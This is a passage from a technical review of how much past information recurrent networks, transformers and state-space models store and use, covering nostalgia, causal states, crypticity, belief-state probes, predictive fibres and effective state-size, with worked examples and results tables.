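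The networks trained without noise were well below the frontier, while those trained with it came close. LSTMs were less efficient than the simpler designs, possibly because they are harder to optimise. Replacing the usual training objective with a contrastive one made little difference. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the amount of information but did not bring the networks closer to the frontier. Dong and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leads networks to extract more information about the past than prediction requires.

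At the same noise level, the networks trained with noise had more information about both the past and the future than the ordinary networks, so storing too much cannot alone explain the difference. For each bit about the past that survived the noise, the ordinary networks had less information about the future. This may be because ordinary training gives a network no incentive to store predictive information in large differences between values, so noise added afterwards can hide it. If so, the gap reflects both fragile storage and unnecessary storage, and the experiment does not separate the two.

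The noise also affected only the copy of the state that the output layer read. The network carried a deterministic recurrent state to the next step, so the experiment limited the information the outputs could use without limiting what the system held.

Experiments with hand-drawn sketches give more direct evidence of information without predictive value. Dong and colleagues trained networks on 11 categories of drawing, with between 100 and 5,000 examples of each. With 100 examples, more noise improved predictions on new drawings. With 5,000, more noise no longer helped much, but networks trained with enough noise to remove much of the past information still predicted about as well. In another test, with 100 drawings of sheep, future information stopped rising once past information reached about 4 nats, or 5.8 bits. Networks near that level also produced the best continuations of unfinished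 drawings. Because each noise level required a separate network, these results show that a network can do without the extra information, but not that a network already trained to store it makes no use of it.

### Later tests on recurrent networks

Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, avoided adding noise by training LSTMs in which every value of the hidden output is either −1 or 1. With d units there are 2^d possible patterns, so for small d a researcher can count how often each occurs and calculate the entropy directly. Because the network is deterministic, this entropy equals the pattern's information about the inputs.

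Their task was to classify a whole sequence, so the target was a label rather than the future inputs. One experiment used 150-step sequences from two classes, and some networks also received a signal that the sequence was ending. Without the signal, the entropy was about 3.5 at both step 140 and step 150, after an earlier fall. With a signal at the last step, it fell from 5.2 to 3.4, and with a signal over the last ten steps, it fell from 5.3 to 2.5. At the last step, the task requires only the label, but even the lowest of these entropies is well above that of a two-class label, so these networks also held more information than they needed.

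Another experiment by Kopp and colleagues suggests that a network may discard information for reasons unrelated to what comes next. They trained networks on sequences that mixed informative stretches with random noise, then tested them on alternating stretches of each. Networks whose training sequences had always ended informatively lost entropy during the informative stretches, while those whose training sequences had ended in noise did the opposite. The researchers attribute this to the network using the same weights at every step, so that it applies the compression learned for the final step whenever it is in a similar condition. The measured entropy also excludes an LSTM's cell state, a second set of values that is continuous, so a fall in entropy may not mean that the system has lost the information.

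*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on 60 LSTM and GRU networks, with 16 to 256 units per layer, trained on the movements of walkers on a grid. Three numbers calculated from the walker's position and the time elapsed are enough to predict the next move. The networks' hidden states contained these numbers but also varied in additional directions. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that networks hold more than a minimal summary, but extra variation is weaker evidence than extra bits, because a network that stores both a number and its square has a state that varies in more directions without containing any more information about the past.

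### Predictable inputs and useful state

Even exact values of past and future information would not identify the state that a task requires. In the three-bit memory, the system has to report G, and nothing reads K. Suppose every later input begins with a header that repeats the value of K. K then has 1 bit of information about the past and 1 bit about the future, so its nostalgia is 0. G has 1 bit about the past and none about the future, so its nostalgia is 1 bit. A designer who removed the slot with the most nostalgia would remove G, which the task requires, and keep K.

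Bialek and colleagues argue that nonpredictive information is useless to an organism, because acting takes time and only information about the world at the time of action can guide it. This argument is sound if "the future" includes whatever determines the consequences of an action. It fails in this example because the future inputs don't include the correct answer. If the system were shown the correct answer as a final input, G would also have 1 bit of information about the future. K would keep its bit, so the measure would no longer reject G but still wouldn't reject K.

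A system can also have high future information and still make poor predictions. *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed* (2023) uses Fano's inequality to convert the remaining uncertainty about the next input into a minimum error rate. In the example with repeating inputs, a system that stores the latest input has 0.88 bits of uncertainty left, so it must be wrong at least 30 percent of the time. If it stores only the older input, the minimum is 42 percent. These minimums apply to the best possible readout. A system that ignores what it stores, like the three-bit system that always answers 0, can do worse with the same future information.

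Agents raise a further problem because their actions affect their later inputs. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) defines a predictive gap for this case as the information that past actions and inputs provide about the next input once the agent's memory is known. The paper also finds that a passive system must be predictive to be as energy-efficient as possible, while an agent that can affect its environment must balance prediction against forgetting.

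The limits on future information change as well. Suppose an agent picks one of eight file names at random, saves a file under that name and later sees the name in a list of files. Before it reads the list, its memory of the choice contains no information about past inputs and 3 bits about a future one, so its nostalgia is −3 bits. The agent has made part of its future predictable, and those 3 bits count as predictive even if the task doesn't depend on the name.

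## Pasts that lead to the same future

In the example with repeating inputs, a system that stores only the latest input has 0.88 bits of nostalgia, but it can't discard any of its state without making worse predictions. We can separate this kind of nostalgia from waste only if we know how much state a perfect predictor needs. The standard approach is to check whether two pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future. If they do, a predictor doesn't need to distinguish them.

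### Which pasts a predictor can merge

John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out a version of this idea in the 1950s for machines that accept some strings of symbols and reject others. Two strings belong to the same class if, whatever you append to both, the machine must accept both results or reject both. If the machine has to accept strings with an even number of 1s, there are two classes, one for even counts and one for odd. The smallest deterministic machine for such a task has exactly one state per class.

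Causal states apply the same idea to random processes. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced them in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, set out the theory in full. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past)

for every future of every length. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, C = H(S), where S is the current causal state.

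Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state is a sufficient statistic for the future, and that no other optimal predictor has a state with lower entropy. The second result holds because a predictor that used one state for pasts from two different causal states would make the same prediction for both, and would be wrong for at least one. An optimal predictor can therefore split causal states but cannot combine them, and splitting never lowers the entropy.

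The definition covers futures of every length because two pasts can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the observer does not know where in the cycle the sequence began. After either 01 or 10, the observer should give even odds for the next symbol. But if that symbol is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100). A predictor that treated 01 and 10 as the same state would get one of these wrong.

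A state that predicts only the next observation can be enough to predict the whole future if the system can compute each new state from just the previous state and the new observation. *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) proves this for a broad class of processes. In the example above, the odds for the next symbol don't meet this condition, because the same odds followed by the same symbol can lead to different new odds. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi use the term "predictive states" instead of "causal states" because the definition concerns probabilities, not cause and effect.

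This idea has many independent versions. One is the predictive-state representation, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001. It represents a system's state as a list of probabilities for chosen future events, called tests. Because the tests refer to things an observer can see, two systems with quite different hidden states can have the same predictive-state representation.

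Which pasts can be merged depends on what counts as the future. In the three-bit memory, the system must report G, nothing reads K, and no later input depends on the memory's contents. If the future means later inputs, all pasts therefore merge into one class, and a perfect predictor needs no state. Defining the future as the correct answer instead gives two equally likely classes, one for each value of G, and a statistical complexity of 1 bit. Pasts that differ only in K then fall in the same class, so this criterion separates G from K, which neither persistence nor nostalgia could do. The Execution Information Requirement (EIR) applies a similar criterion to an agent's task, but uses the worst case instead of an average. The criterion identifies only required information, so the classes are the same for a system that reports G and one that always answers 0.

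### Nostalgia in the smallest possible predictor

The golden mean process shows how much nostalgia even the smallest optimal predictor can have. After a 1, the process produces 1 or 0 with equal probability. After a 0, it always produces a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. The process is named after the golden ratio because the number of allowed sequences grows by close to that factor with each added symbol.

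The process has two causal states, because the last symbol settles the odds for everything that follows. Half of all 1s precede a 0, so 1s are twice as common as 0s, and the causal states have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The statistical complexity is

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.9183 bits.

The next symbol has the same entropy, 0.9183 bits. Once the causal state is known, the next symbol is a fair choice two-thirds of the time and certain otherwise, which leaves 0.6667 bits of uncertainty. Later symbols add no information about the current state. The predictive information is therefore 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.2516 bits, as *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) also reports.

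The smallest optimal predictor holds 0.918 bits about the past and 0.252 bits about the future, so it has 0.667 bits of nostalgia. None of that nostalgia can be removed, because the predictor has only two states, and merging them would leave it with no information about the future.

The nostalgia comes from uncertainty about the last symbol that remains even when the future is known. If the next symbol is a 0, the last symbol must have been a 1. If the next symbol is a 1, the last symbol is equally likely to have been a 0, which forces a 1, or a 1, which allows either symbol. Later symbols never reveal which it was, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains in this case, which occurs two-thirds of the time. The predictor still needed to know the last symbol to give the right odds before the next symbol arrived.

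*Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) calls this quantity crypticity and defines it as state information shared with the past that is not passed on to the future. For a predictor that stores exactly the causal state, crypticity equals nostalgia. In the example with repeating inputs, the causal states are the two possible values of the latest input, so the 0.88 bits are also crypticity.

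The Even Process, by contrast, has no crypticity. In this process, 1s occur only in runs of even length. After an even number of 1s since the last 0, the process makes a fair choice between 0 and 1, and after an odd number it must produce a 1. These are its two causal states, again with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The future reveals the state, because the position of the next 0 shows whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. As *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) explains, the two processes have the same statistical complexity and the same rate of new information per symbol, but their pasts and futures share different amounts of information.

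The table compares several optimal predictors for these processes, with values calculated from the definitions. Removable state is the uncertainty about the predictor's state that remains once the causal state is known.

| Process | What the predictor stores | Entropy of the state | Future information | Nostalgia | Removable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean | last symbol | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits | 0.667 bits | 0 bits |
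| Golden mean | last two symbols | 1.585 bits | 0.252 bits | 1.333 bits | 0.667 bits |
| Golden mean | last symbol and a private coin flip | 1.918 bits | 0.252 bits | 0.667 bits | 1 bit |
| Even Process | whether the current run of 1s is odd or even | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Nostalgia can include state that isn't removable and miss state that is. The first predictor has nostalgia but no removable state, while the third has the same nostalgia and one removable bit. Nostalgia doesn't include the coin flip because the flip carries no information about past inputs. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* uses the term gauge information for state like this, which remains uncertain even when all past and future inputs are known.

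For an optimal predictor, the amount of removable state equals the entropy of its state minus the statistical complexity of the process. This formula can fail when the predictor is not optimal. Suppose a system receives the golden mean process but stores only a private coin flip. Its state has 1 bit of entropy, so the formula gives 0.08 bits of removable state, but the whole bit could be removed without making its predictions worse.

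### When there are too many classes to store

Many processes have infinitely many causal states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that the belief states of a hidden Markov model, an observer's probabilities for its hidden conditions, match the causal states one to one unless the model is redundant, for example because two of its hidden conditions behave identically. After each symbol x, an ideal observer updates the belief state η by

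η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is a row of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing x while moving from one hidden condition to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Even a model with three hidden conditions can produce endlessly many different belief states this way.

A system with too little memory to distinguish all pasts with different futures must merge some whose futures are only similar. How much accuracy it loses depends on what it has to do next. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) studies hidden Markov models in which every transition has a positive probability. In these models, the number of bits a system needs to answer any question about future events with error at most ε grows only with log(1/ε), no matter how far ahead the events are. Each new observation helps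 to correct the rounding errors in the stored belief.

Feng and Meng found that generating a sequence can require more memory. When a model feeds its own outputs back into its state, the errors in its successive predictions add up. If the visible outputs fully determine the state, keeping the total error over T symbols below ε can take on the order of log(T/ε) bits of memory. The memory needed no longer depends on T if the error allowance is set per symbol, as in the usual measures of language-model performance, or if the model can keep a private random state.

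Once two pasts have led to the same state, the system treats them identically after every shared continuation. Suppose a system must always report how many of the last 1,000 bits were 1s. The count fits in 10 bits, but to update it, the system has to subtract the bit leaving the window, which the count does not contain. For a source in which each bit is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier, Feng and Meng prove that keeping the count within a fixed average error takes memory proportional to n. A measure based only on the current answer would therefore underestimate the state such a system requires.

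### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next token represent belief states. They looked in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to at each token position. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden conditions and three visible symbols. Its belief states fit inside a triangle and form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

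The researchers used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional view of the 64-dimensional residual stream that matched the ideal belief states. The fractal appeared in that view and became clearer during training. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers randomly reassigned belief states to inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method alone.

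The second process, Random-Random-XOR, can show whether a transformer keeps information about the more distant future. Mess3 cannot, because its belief states correspond closely to its next-token probabilities. Random-Random-XOR repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of belief states with the distances between their representations in the transformer, and found a close match (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-token probabilities matched the distances between representations much less closely (R² = 0.31).

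The transformer keeps these distinctions even though its training only rewards next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction that doesn't affect the current prediction can change the right prediction later in the sequence. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory implies that a recurrent network must retain all the information the past provides about the whole future to predict each next token optimally. The argument is weaker for transformers because they can look back at earlier tokens.

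In the second experiment, the full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so a measurement at one layer could miss it. The final layer's output is also a poor place to look for state that a transformer carries forward. Later positions read only keys and values, which the network computes from the inputs to each layer, so the final layer's output at one position can affect later positions only through any token the model then generates.

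A successful probe does not show that the network has to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without doing so. Their experiments used at most five hidden conditions and three visible symbols, and they did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions.

Later work moved closer to ordinary language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a student model trained on text from a teacher model that the experimenters steered through a ring of eight hidden states. A linear fit on 4,000 documents recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the student's activations in another 1,000, although the student's beliefs were noisier. A control model with equal exposure to the eight states came within about 0.08 of the student's R². After enough tokens in one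 state, a model can recognise that state without knowing what usually comes before it, so the student could reach most of its score without learning how one state leads to another.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested six open models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, each 20,000 tokens long. Its linear probes reached peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The experimenters also moved the activations at the last ten positions towards those for a different belief state. Doing this in the final third of the layers shifted the models' predictions to match the new belief, with about the same accuracy as in the unmodified model. Inserting an unrelated belief did not produce this shift. After interventions in the early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction, much as other components can compensate for disabled attention heads.

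These interventions are good evidence that the models use something in the belief representation. But changing the belief also changes the next-token probabilities, and that alone could explain the effect. The experimenters therefore also changed the representation in ways that left the next-token probabilities the same. These changes altered what probes could read in later layers, but whether they affected later predictions is unresolved. A measure of predictive state most needs to test this part of the belief, which matters only for predictions beyond the next token.

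### Information that outlives its purpose

The theory of causal states sets a minimum for what an optimal predictor must store, but a trained network may store more. An informal experiment with toy transformers, described in a forum post, followed up on Shai and colleagues' work by adding a coin flip that affected the training sequences for a time and then had no further effect. Long afterward, the residual stream still contained the result of the flip.

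The experimenter then removed the direction that encoded the coin. This did not affect prediction accuracy once the coin had stopped mattering, but it sharply increased the model's error while the coin still mattered, which suggests that the method had found the right direction. Once it stops mattering, the coin is a trained network's counterpart to slot K in the three-bit memory, because the state still contains it but nothing depends on it.

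When a sequence contained one coin, narrowing the residual stream was not enough to remove it, probably because attention could recover the coin from earlier tokens. When sequences contained several coins, each relevant for a different stretch, the narrower models discarded the oldest first. All of these coins had become useless, so the result does not show whether a model short of space would keep an old coin that still mattered. A recurrent network or a state-space model would be a stricter test of forgetting because neither can go back to earlier tokens.

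### Predictive fibres

Causal states group pasts, but removing information a network doesn't need, or at least keeping noise from building up in it, requires knowing which hidden states are interchangeable. The preprint *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a predictive fibre as a set of hidden states with the same expected result on every future test. A change to the hidden state is safe if it stays within the fibre.

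As with causal states, the fibres depend on the choice of test. For the three-bit system that wrongly answers with K, if the test is the system's own answer, the fibres group memories by the value of K, so K must stay fixed to preserve that answer. If the test is the correct answer, they group memories by G instead. Comparing the two sets of fibres shows that the system uses K but needs G to answer correctly.

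A direction that can be removed from a hidden state without changing future outputs need not correspond to any single unit. Suppose a hidden state has two values, a and b, and all future outputs depend only on their sum. Setting b to 0 would change the outputs, but replacing (a, b) with (a + b, 0) would preserve them because the sum stays the same. This replacement moves the state along its fibre, the set of states that produce the same future outputs, and leaves one free value instead of two.

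Zhang and Xu prove a general limit of this kind. Let the hidden state have d dimensions and let k be the number of dimensions in which it can vary the predictions. A correction that leaves all predictions unchanged can remove at most d − k independent directions. To see why, write π(h) for the predictions that follow from hidden state h, and Q(h) for the corrected state. Since the correction must not affect the predictions,

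π(Q(h)) = π(h).

At a state that the correction leaves unchanged, differentiating both sides gives Dπ·DQ = Dπ. Dπ has rank k, meaning that it responds to k independent directions, so DQ must have rank at least k and can send at most d − k independent directions to zero. This result requires π to be smooth near that state, but it does not depend on the type of network.

### Correcting discrete and continuous memories

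Within these limits, a system can correct errors in a discrete memory exactly. If it stores a bit as the number 0 or 1, it can recover from any error smaller than 0.5 by rounding to the nearer value. This also works for any finite set of predictive states if the hidden states that encode them are far enough apart.

Zhang and Xu tested this on an automaton with eight states, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 at every step. Without correction, the error in the state was 0.670. Moving the hidden state to the nearest valid one at each step reduced the error to 0.187, compared with 0.254 for a recurrent network trained with noise. Some error remains because noise occasionally moves the hidden state closer to a wrong state than to the right one.

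Rounding cannot protect a memory that may take any value in a continuous range. If the system stores 0.50 and noise adds 0.01, the result is identical to a correctly stored 0.51. Zhang and Xu prove that adding dimensions does not solve this problem. To correct every error up to some fixed size, each value would need its own non-overlapping region of the hidden space. A finite-dimensional space has room for only countably many such regions, but a continuous range contains uncountably many values.

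The integrator test shows the effect of ignoring this difference. The hidden state had one continuous memory value and two coordinates that contained only noise. When the correction set the noise coordinates to zero and left the memory alone, the memory's root-mean-square error was 0.108. When it multiplied all three coordinates by 0.78, the error rose to 0.574. Repeating that multiplication for ten steps would leave only about 8 percent of the original value. Shrinking every direction achieves the stability that designers of recurrent networks often want, but it does so by erasing the information the network should store.

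Zhang and Xu constructed this example knowing in advance which coordinates were noise, so it illustrates the theorem more than it tests a trained network. The remaining error of 0.108 comes from noise in the memory value itself. Corrections within the fibre cannot remove it, because they leave the state's predictions unchanged. Only new observations can reduce it. If each step adds an error of up to b, and an observation every H steps reduces the accumulated error to a fraction κ of its size, the error stays below roughly Hb/(1 − κ). With an error of 0.01 per step and an observation every 20 steps that halves the accumulated error, the limit is about 0.4.

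In a more realistic test, Zhang and Xu used a recurrent network with a 64-dimensional linear memory that received images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They chose 14 outputs to protect, covering the digit's identity and aspects of the remaining pixels. Contracting only the directions that did not affect these outputs gave a classification error of 0.101, while contracting all directions gave 0.863.

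The correction is designed to protect the 14 outputs, so a direction that affects only some other output could still shrink. The fibres found in a trained network are valid only for the chosen tests, and the number of trials needed to certify them rises steeply with k.

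## How much of its state a sequence model uses

A model with a large state may use only a small part of it. For the layers that carry state in most current sequence models, a researcher can calculate how much of its state a layer uses from the layer's weights, without choosing a set of future tests. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) call this quantity effective state-size (ESS) in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*.

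### From a layer to a rank

Attention, convolutions and linear recurrences all compute their outputs as weighted sums of inputs. For an input sequence u, the outputs are

y = T(u)u,

where the entry T_ij is the weight of input j in output i. Entries with j > i are zero because an output can't depend on later inputs. In some layers T is fixed after training. In others, including attention and Mamba, it varies with the input.

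The layer carries information into step i through the weights in H_i, the block of T with rows from i onward and columns before i. These are all the weights that connect a past input to a present or later output. The ESS at step i is the rank of H_i, which is the number of linearly independent rows.

The rank is a count of state because past inputs can reach later outputs only through the state. If the state has n numbers, H_i is a product of two matrices,

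H_i = O_i C_i,

where C_i maps past inputs to the n numbers and O_i maps those numbers to the outputs. Such a product has rank n at most, so no recurrence can produce the same outputs with fewer numbers than the rank of H_i. If T is fixed, that many numbers are also enough. Parnichkun and colleagues prove this by factoring each block through the smallest possible state and building a recurrence from the factors.

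An exponential average has rank 1 no matter how long its memory is. Its update is s_{i+1} = a s_i + (1 − a)u_i and its output is s_i, so T_ij = (1 − a)a^(i−1−j). Each row of H_i is the row above it multiplied by a, so H_i has rank 1 whether a is 0.5 or 0.999. An input's influence halves at every step in the first case and takes about 700 steps to halve in the second.

A three-step delay line, with y_i = u_{i−3}, has rank 3. At step i, the last three inputs have not yet come out, and the part of H_i that connects them to the next three outputs is

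1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

with zeros everywhere else. The rank falls near the end of the sequence, because at the last step only one of the three inputs can still appear.

ESS therefore measures how many independent numbers the state holds, not how long they last or how many bits they contain. Marzen's one-unit network can store a whole history of coin flips in the digits of one number, and its ESS is 1. Unlike past information measured with added noise, ESS does not change when the state is rescaled, because T stays the same if the output weights compensate.

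The block has to include later outputs as well as the present one. *Discrete history operators* (2026) analyses memories that summarise their history as a list of coefficients. Reporting one coefficient at a given moment takes one number, but keeping coefficient q (counting from 0) up to date can take q + 1 numbers.

### When the weights depend on the input

For a layer whose weights vary with the input, ESS is only a lower bound on the state it needs. Suppose a linear attention layer stores eight values under eight independent keys, and every later query in the sequence retrieves the third value. All the rows of H_i are identical, and the ESS is 1. One stored number would be enough for this sequence, but the layer has to store the values before it receives the queries that determine which one is needed. If the later queries had retrieved all eight values, the ESS would have been 8.

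Parnichkun and colleagues also describe a causal version, the rank of C_i alone, which does not depend on later queries. It is 8 in both cases. The causal version is closer to measuring what the layer holds, while ESS is closer to measuring what the layer uses on one particular sequence.

The paper gives ESS as the smaller of the ranks of O_i and C_i, but ESS can be lower. If a layer writes only to the first number in its state and reads only the second, O_i and C_i both have rank 1, but their product H_i is zero. The first number is then like slot K in the three-bit memory.

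### Computing it in practice

Trained layers seldom have an exact low rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues use the singular values σ_1, σ_2, … of H_i, which give the strength of each independent route from past inputs to later outputs. Tolerance-ESS counts the singular values above a chosen threshold τ. This is the smallest rank with which another matrix can approximate H_i to within τ. Entropy-ESS needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get p_m and computes

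exp(−Σ p_m ln p_m).

For singular values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, tolerance-ESS is 3 with a threshold of 0.001 and 2 with a threshold of 0.05, while entropy-ESS is about 1.42. Entropy-ESS ignores the overall strength of the block. If the delay line multiplied its outputs by 0.0001, its entropy-ESS would still be 3, but its tolerance-ESS at a threshold of 0.001 would be 0. Parnichkun and colleagues use entropy-ESS for most comparisons and tolerance-ESS for layers whose weights on the past may be close to zero.

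For ℓ inputs and d separate channels, computing the singular values at one step takes time proportional to dℓ³, so doubling the length multiplies the time by eight. If the layer mixes its channels, the time is proportional to (dℓ)³. For a recurrent layer that stores only n numbers per channel, a faster method takes time proportional to dℓ²n. With 2,048 inputs and n = 16, that is 128 times less than dℓ³, ignoring constant factors.

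### Recall experiments

Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models with two attention layers, using one of four types of attention in each model. Linear attention adds each input to its state without decay. Weighted linear attention multiplies the state by learned decay rates, and gated linear attention computes those rates from the input. These three types had a capacity of 8 to 128 numbers per channel. The capacity of softmax attention, the standard type in transformers, grows with sequence length.

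In the main task, the input contained between 8 and 128 key–value pairs, and the model had to recall the values for given keys. ESS divided by the number of pairs correlated with final accuracy more strongly than capacity divided by the number of pairs, and much more strongly than ESS alone. Because more pairs make the task harder, dividing by their number would produce some correlation for almost any measure, so the comparison with capacity is stronger evidence for ESS than the correlation itself.

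The table gives the average results with 128 pairs, using a threshold of 0.001 to calculate the share of the state in use.

| Layer type | Capacity per channel | Share of capacity used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Linear attention | 128 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Weighted linear attention | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weighted linear attention | 128 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gated linear attention | 8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
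| Gated linear attention | 128 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With 8 numbers per channel, linear attention used its whole state and still failed, so it needed more capacity. Parnichkun and colleagues call this state saturation. The weighted and gated layers failed even with 128 numbers and left most of them unused, which the researchers call state collapse. Their explanation is that repeated multiplication by decay rates below 1 drives the weights on old inputs towards zero.

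They tested this by adding a training penalty that pushed the decay rates towards 1. Without the penalty, the weighted and gated models did worse than linear attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and with it they did better. Capacity was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the improvement. But the penalty also makes old inputs last longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a higher rank.

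### Where the correlation fails

Entropy-ESS and accuracy are less reliably correlated within a single training run. In gated linear attention, their correlation was close to 1 with 8 numbers per channel and 32 pairs. With 128 numbers per channel, it was about 0 for 8 pairs and −0.5 for 128 pairs. When a model has ample capacity and the task is easy, it can improve without using more of its state.

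The choice between entropy-ESS and tolerance-ESS also matters more than Parnichkun and colleagues suggest. They write that the two versions show similar trends, but the results for linear attention differ sharply. Across 25 combinations of capacity and number of pairs, accuracy correlated positively with entropy-ESS in 20 and with tolerance-ESS in only 4. Linear attention often used nearly all of its state as measured by tolerance-ESS, which may have left little room for that measure to rise as accuracy improved.

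The other two tasks gave mixed results. In selective copying, where a model must reproduce certain tokens and skip the rest, ESS and accuracy rose together in more settings than in the recall task. In the compression task, where a model must pack a sequence into a single token's representation, the correlations were weaker, and some were close to −1 for softmax attention. The researchers suggest that this task was harder and made training unstable. In both tasks, ESS adjusted for task difficulty still predicted final accuracy better than adjusted capacity did.

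### Shrinking and enlarging the state

If a layer uses few of its state's dimensions, a smaller layer should be able to replace it. Parnichkun and colleagues trained small student layers to imitate gated linear attention layers whose state has 256 numbers per channel. At every student size from 16 to 128, the students were worse at imitating layers with a higher effective state size (ESS).

In one model with an accuracy of 0.90, the first layer had a lower ESS than the second. Replacing the first layer with a 16-number student reduced accuracy to 0.73, while replacing the second reduced it to 0.05. With 128-number students, accuracy was 0.91 and 0.88, respectively. ESS can be used here to choose which layer to shrink before training a student. The two layers also do different jobs, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

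In *StateX*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) enlarged the states of two trained language models with about 1.3 billion parameters each. In one, a gated linear attention model, they merged a layer's heads into a single head, which lets the state combine any key dimension with any value dimension. If the layer had H heads, its state becomes H times larger without adding parameters. In the other, Mamba2, they widened the keys and queries. They changed only four layers in each model and then trained both on another 10 billion tokens.

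The total state grew by about half in both models, but accuracy improved much more in the gated model. Compared with ordinary further training, average accuracy on tests that hide a fact in up to 64,000 tokens of text rose from 26.0 to 42.2 percent for the gated model and from 33.2 to 39.2 percent for Mamba2. A larger state helps only if the model learns to use it, and Shen and colleagues found that keeping the old weights in the enlarged parts could hurt performance, so they reset those weights.

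### The rank of the state itself

Work from 2026 often measures the rank of the state rather than the rank of the map to the outputs. In linear attention, the state is a matrix S, the sum of the outer products of keys and values. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) defines rank utilization as the effective rank of S divided by the largest rank its dimensions allow. *SPARE* (2026) instead counts the fewest singular values whose squares add up to a chosen fraction of the total. It cites earlier studies reporting that these ranks are often low and vary considerably between layers and heads.

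The rank of S is quicker to compute than the ESS, but it measures something different. Suppose a layer stores the same value under eight independent keys. S then has rank 1, but the ESS is 8 if later queries use all eight keys, because eight different values could have reached the outputs. If instead the eight values are independent but every later query retrieves the third, S has rank 8 and the ESS is 1. *SPARE* also warns that a low rank does not show which directions hold important information or whether they stay the same over time. Keeping only the strongest directions could therefore remove a weak one that the task requires.

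### End-of-text markers in language models

In language models, ESS changes as the text moves from one subject to another. Parnichkun and colleagues joined unrelated sentences with the token that marks the end of a text, and ESS dropped at each marker. In Falcon Mamba 7B, a state-space model, the drops were much smaller when a full stop replaced the marker. In attention models of similar size, the replacement made little difference.

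They then trained four models with a billion parameters each, one for each layer type. The drops were largest in softmax attention, followed by gated and then weighted linear attention, and linear attention had none. The models' ability to predict a token from an earlier occurrence of the same word pair followed nearly the same order. Linear attention used the largest share of its state among the recurrent types in the synthetic tests, so high use alone does not ensure good recall in ordinary text. Because there was only one model of each type, the experiment can't separate the effect of these drops from that of other differences between the layers.

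ESS can drop without the model erasing anything. Softmax attention keeps the keys and values from before the marker in its cache, but gives them less weight in later outputs. A recurrent layer, however, may have erased the old content.

### Irrelevant state that reaches the output

Unlike the persistence scores, ESS can exclude slot K. If a layer stores K but gives it no weight in any output, K adds nothing to the rank. But if the layer copies K into its output and the next layer doesn't use K, K still counts as much as G, the value the system must report.

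A layer can have a high effective state-size (ESS) because it passes on tokens that the task does not require. Suppose a task depends only on the first of 100 tokens. A layer that keeps just that token has an ESS of 1. A layer that repeats all 100 tokens after a delay of 100 steps has an ESS of 100 when the repetition starts, but is no more useful for the task. A third layer that keeps only the second token also has an ESS of 1, although it lacks the token the task requires.

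During training on the recall task, ESS was sometimes high without useful memory. In the three recurrent types, ESS fell sharply during roughly the first ten epochs, while accuracy did not change. The layers were passing many combinations of past inputs to their outputs before the models had learned to recall anything. In softmax attention, ESS rose at first and then kept falling even after the model had solved the task, so part of the earlier rank was unnecessary for correct answers. Researchers have to trace a layer's output through the rest of the network with probes and interventions to find out which part of it matters.

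## Finding which part of a network holds the state

G is easy to find in the three-bit memory because it has its own slot. But a trained network can store the same bit in several places, or spread it over parts that individually carry no information about it. Different measurements then give different answers about where the network keeps G.

### Copies and splits

Suppose a memory keeps one copy of G in part A and another in part B. Each part has 1 bit of information about G, but A adds nothing once B is known, so erasing one copy loses no information about G. Erasing A may still change the system's answer if the output layer reads only A.

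Suppose A stores a fresh coin flip R, and B stores R XOR G. Neither part alone has any information about G, but together they determine it, so erasing either part loses the whole bit.

| Part of the memory | I(part; G) | I(part; G \| rest) | Information about G lost by erasing the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only slot with G | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
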